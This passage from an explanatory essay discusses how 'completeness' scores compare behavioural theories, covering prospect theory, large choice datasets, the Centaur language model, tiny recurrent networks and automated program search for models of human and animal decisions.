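| Imitating a fair coin | Always 50% | Expecting tosses to balance out | 14% |

In the games, each player picks one of three options without knowing the other's choice. Cognitive hierarchy theory assumes that people differ in how many steps ahead they reason about each other, but for these games its predictions reduce to the simple rule of picking the option with the highest average payoff. In one game, the first option paid 40, 10 or 70, depending on the opponent's choice, the second paid 20, 80 or 0, and the third paid 30, 100 or 60. The averages are 40, 33 and 63, so the rule predicts the third option.

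Where one option had a much higher average than the others, this rule predicted 72% of choices correctly, almost as many as the lookup table's 73%. The rule predicted only 56%, against the table's 66%, on games like the example, in which both players would earn 80 if both picked the second option. Presumably it did worse there because some people hope for that outcome.

In the coin experiment, people typed eight heads or tails as if they were tossing a fair coin, and the task was to predict the eighth from the first seven. The better of two existing theories, in which people switch too often after a run, was only 14% complete. But a table with eight entries, one for each possible number of heads among the first seven, was 59% complete. So the low score was due to the particular theory researchers had, and a description about as short did much better.

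Completeness also depends on what information a predictor may use. When the researchers sorted the Zurich students into three groups by their answers to five of the gambles, the lowest achievable error on the remaining gambles fell from 65.58 to 55.45. Prospect theory was again about 95% complete when fitted to each group separately. So a theory can capture nearly everything that payoffs and probabilities predict and still miss a good deal about the people choosing.

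### Theories that fit almost any data

A theory might also score well because it is flexible enough to fit any data. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang tested this in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?* by inventing 1,000 sets of answers to 25 of the Zurich gambles. They chose the answers at random, except that each had to lie between the gamble's two payoffs and a clearly better gamble had to get a higher value, and then fitted prospect theory to each set.

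This version of the theory has only three adjustable parameters, but on average it removed 72% of the naive rule's error on the invented answers, compared with 95% on the real ones. Having few parameters therefore doesn't guarantee that a theory rules much out. A rival theory, based on people's aversion to disappointment, is stricter and removed 53% of the error on the invented answers, but it removed only 27% on the real ones, so the evidence doesn't support its restrictions.

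Most of prospect theory's success comes from how it distorts probabilities. In a 2020 version of the paper, the theory was still 91% complete without its curve for money, and it fitted invented answers much less well than the full theory did. With only the curve for money, the theory reduces to expected utility, which was 18% complete.

Even with this flexibility, the result is some evidence that the task has a simple theory, because three numbers predict nearly everything predictable about people's answers on these gambles, whether or not prospect theory is right about why. The evidence is weak, though, because three numbers would also have described most conceivable patterns of answers fairly well. A high score on real answers to gambles with more outcomes would be stronger evidence, since prospect theory removed only 43% of the error on invented answers for gambles with three outcomes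 and 17% for gambles with six.

The games were a better test from the start. A rule with one adjustable number, in which people are more likely to choose an option the higher its average payoff, was 73% complete on real choices but fitted invented choices badly.

A 2026 extension, *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, changes what counts as a theory. The original measure scores a theory by its best-fitting parameter values, so two theories with the same formula get the same score even if one predicts that γ will be near 0.5 and the other allows any value. The new measure averages over all the values a theory allows, weighted by the probability the theory assigns to each, so a theory that allows many badly fitting values gets a lower score.

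### Ten thousand choice problems

Until recently, data on choices between gambles were too scarce to train a large network. The largest data set had fewer than 300 problems before Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected choices on 9,831 problems for *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*.

They then trained a series of networks, each with more freedom than the last. The most constrained network kept the formula for expected utility and learned only the utility curve. Another kept the formula for prospect theory and learned both the utility curve and the probability weighting curve. The least constrained took all the payoffs and probabilities from both gambles and could combine them in any way.

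The table shows the share of new problems on which each model correctly predicted the more popular gamble. The last column shows each model's completeness, calculated from these shares with random guessing as the naive rule and the unconstrained network's score as the best achievable performance.

| Model | Correct | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility with a learned curve | 81.41% | 90% |
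| Prospect theory with learned curves | 82.33% | 93% |
| Unconstrained network | 84.81% | 100% by definition |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15% | 98% |

Expected utility scores 90% here and 11% on the Zurich gambles, probably mainly because the naive rule here was guessing, which is easier to beat than the expected-value rule used for the Zurich gambles. The ranking is still clear. The unconstrained network beat prospect theory by about 2.5 percentage points, and none of 21 other well-known theories outperformed prospect theory.

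Peterson and colleagues could tell what the classical theories were missing because the networks differed in known ways. The largest improvement came when a gamble's value could depend on the other gamble on offer. Expected utility theory and prospect theory don't allow this, since they give a gamble the same value whatever the alternative.

The researchers next looked for the problems where the network's advantage was greatest. In many of these, every outcome of one gamble was better than every outcome of the other, or people chose between a likely loss and a very uncertain gamble. The researchers used these problems to build the mixture of theories, the model in the table's last row. It has two utility curves, one that treats gains and losses alike and one that gives losses extra weight. It also has two probability curves, one that leaves probabilities as they are and one that exaggerates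 small ones. The model blends the curves according to the gambles in each problem. Where one gamble is better in every outcome, it uses a fixed probability that people will pick the worse one.

The mixture predicted new problems about as well as the unconstrained network and needed less data, so the network's success didn't rule out a more readable model of similar accuracy. The mixture isn't quite a simple theory, because it still uses two neural networks to blend the curves. But Peterson and colleagues found that the blend of utility curves depends mostly on the highest payoff, the lowest payoff and how much the payoffs vary. If a short formula could replace the networks without losing accuracy, the whole model could be written on one page.

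Scarce data may help explain why experts had not found this theory earlier. In the study, the hand-built theories predicted choices better than the networks when data were as limited as in earlier studies, and the networks did better only with more data. Peterson and colleagues suggest that this scarcity had kept psychological theories simple, and they expect theories to become more complex as data sets grow.

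### Centaur and its critics

Later work has supported both large models and very small ones. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) adapted Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to written records of 160 psychology experiments, covering more than 60,000 participants and over 10 million choices. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than existing hand-built models in nearly every experiment, and it also did well on some kinds of task outside its training data.

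*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports that Centaur's developers consider it a candidate for a unified theory of cognition, and criticises them for treating its ability to reproduce behaviour as a sign that it resembles the mechanisms of human thought. That inference is doubtful because a model can predict accurately without capturing the underlying mechanism, just as the networks that predicted orbits did not need Newton's law. As a counterexample, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues showed in 2025 that Centaur could repeat up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, whereas people usually manage about seven.

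Even if the critics are right, Centaur is useful for estimating how well anyone could predict these choices. The 2025 *Nature* version of the paper uses it this way for an experiment in which people chose between two products using expert ratings. The researchers looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and a simple strategy missed, then revised the strategy until it fitted about as well as Centaur. So at least one of the experiments has a short theory that roughly matches the huge model.

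### Very small networks and searched programs

Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, went to the other extreme. They studied tasks in which a person or an animal chooses repeatedly and learns from the rewards. A standard hand-built model keeps an estimate of each option's value and moves it part of the way towards each new reward:

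new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward − old estimate)

If the estimate is 0.5, the learning rate is 0.2 and the reward is 1, the new estimate is 0.6. A recurrent network also carries numbers from one choice to the next, but it learns from data how to update them.

Networks with only one to four units often predicted the choices of individual animals and people better than the classical models, and matched much larger networks. A one-unit network carries a single number, so researchers can show its whole strategy on one graph by plotting how each reward changes that number, though this is harder with four units. The small networks' accuracy is good evidence that the choices in these tasks depend on only a few quantities, and it fits Rudin's argument that noisy problems with many good models are likely to have a simple one.

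In 2025, Pablo Samuel Castro and colleagues searched for programs instead of networks. A language model proposed short programs to predict choices, another program scored them against the data, and the language model wrote variations on the best ones. The researchers tried this on humans, rats and fruit flies doing the same type of reward-learning task. For each species, the search found programs that outperformed the best hand-built models. People can read these programs as explicit hypotheses, although readable code may still contain a lot of arbitrary detail.

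These results cast doubt on the premise that decades of expert work would have found a simple theory if there were one. Experts had studied reward learning extensively, yet an automated search found better models that people can read. The results are compatible with Centaur's success, because Centaur covers a huge variety of experiments. Each experiment could have a short theory even if a theory of all of them were very long.

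### What completeness could decide about other tasks

A lookup table needs many answers to the same question. Photographs and sentences seldom repeat, so researchers studying vision or translation would have to estimate the lowest achievable error from the best learned model. This can overstate a theory's completeness. In the invented example above, suppose the figure of 0.30 came from a network, and a better network later reduced the error to 0.10. The same theory's completeness would fall from 90% to 45%.

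Some tasks avoid this problem because they involve no noise. Tables give the right result for every position in chess endgames with few pieces, so the lowest achievable error there is zero. Anyone who proposed a short rule for such an endgame could calculate exactly how complete the rule was.

Completeness doesn't measure a theory's length, so a lookup table with a million entries can score 100%. Researchers would have to judge separately whether a theory is short enough to grasp. If a short theory scores high, the task has a simple theory at that accuracy. A low score is much weaker evidence that the task lacks one, as with the imitated coin tosses, because the measure applies only to theories somebody has already proposed. For translation, nobody has proposed a short theory that could be scored.
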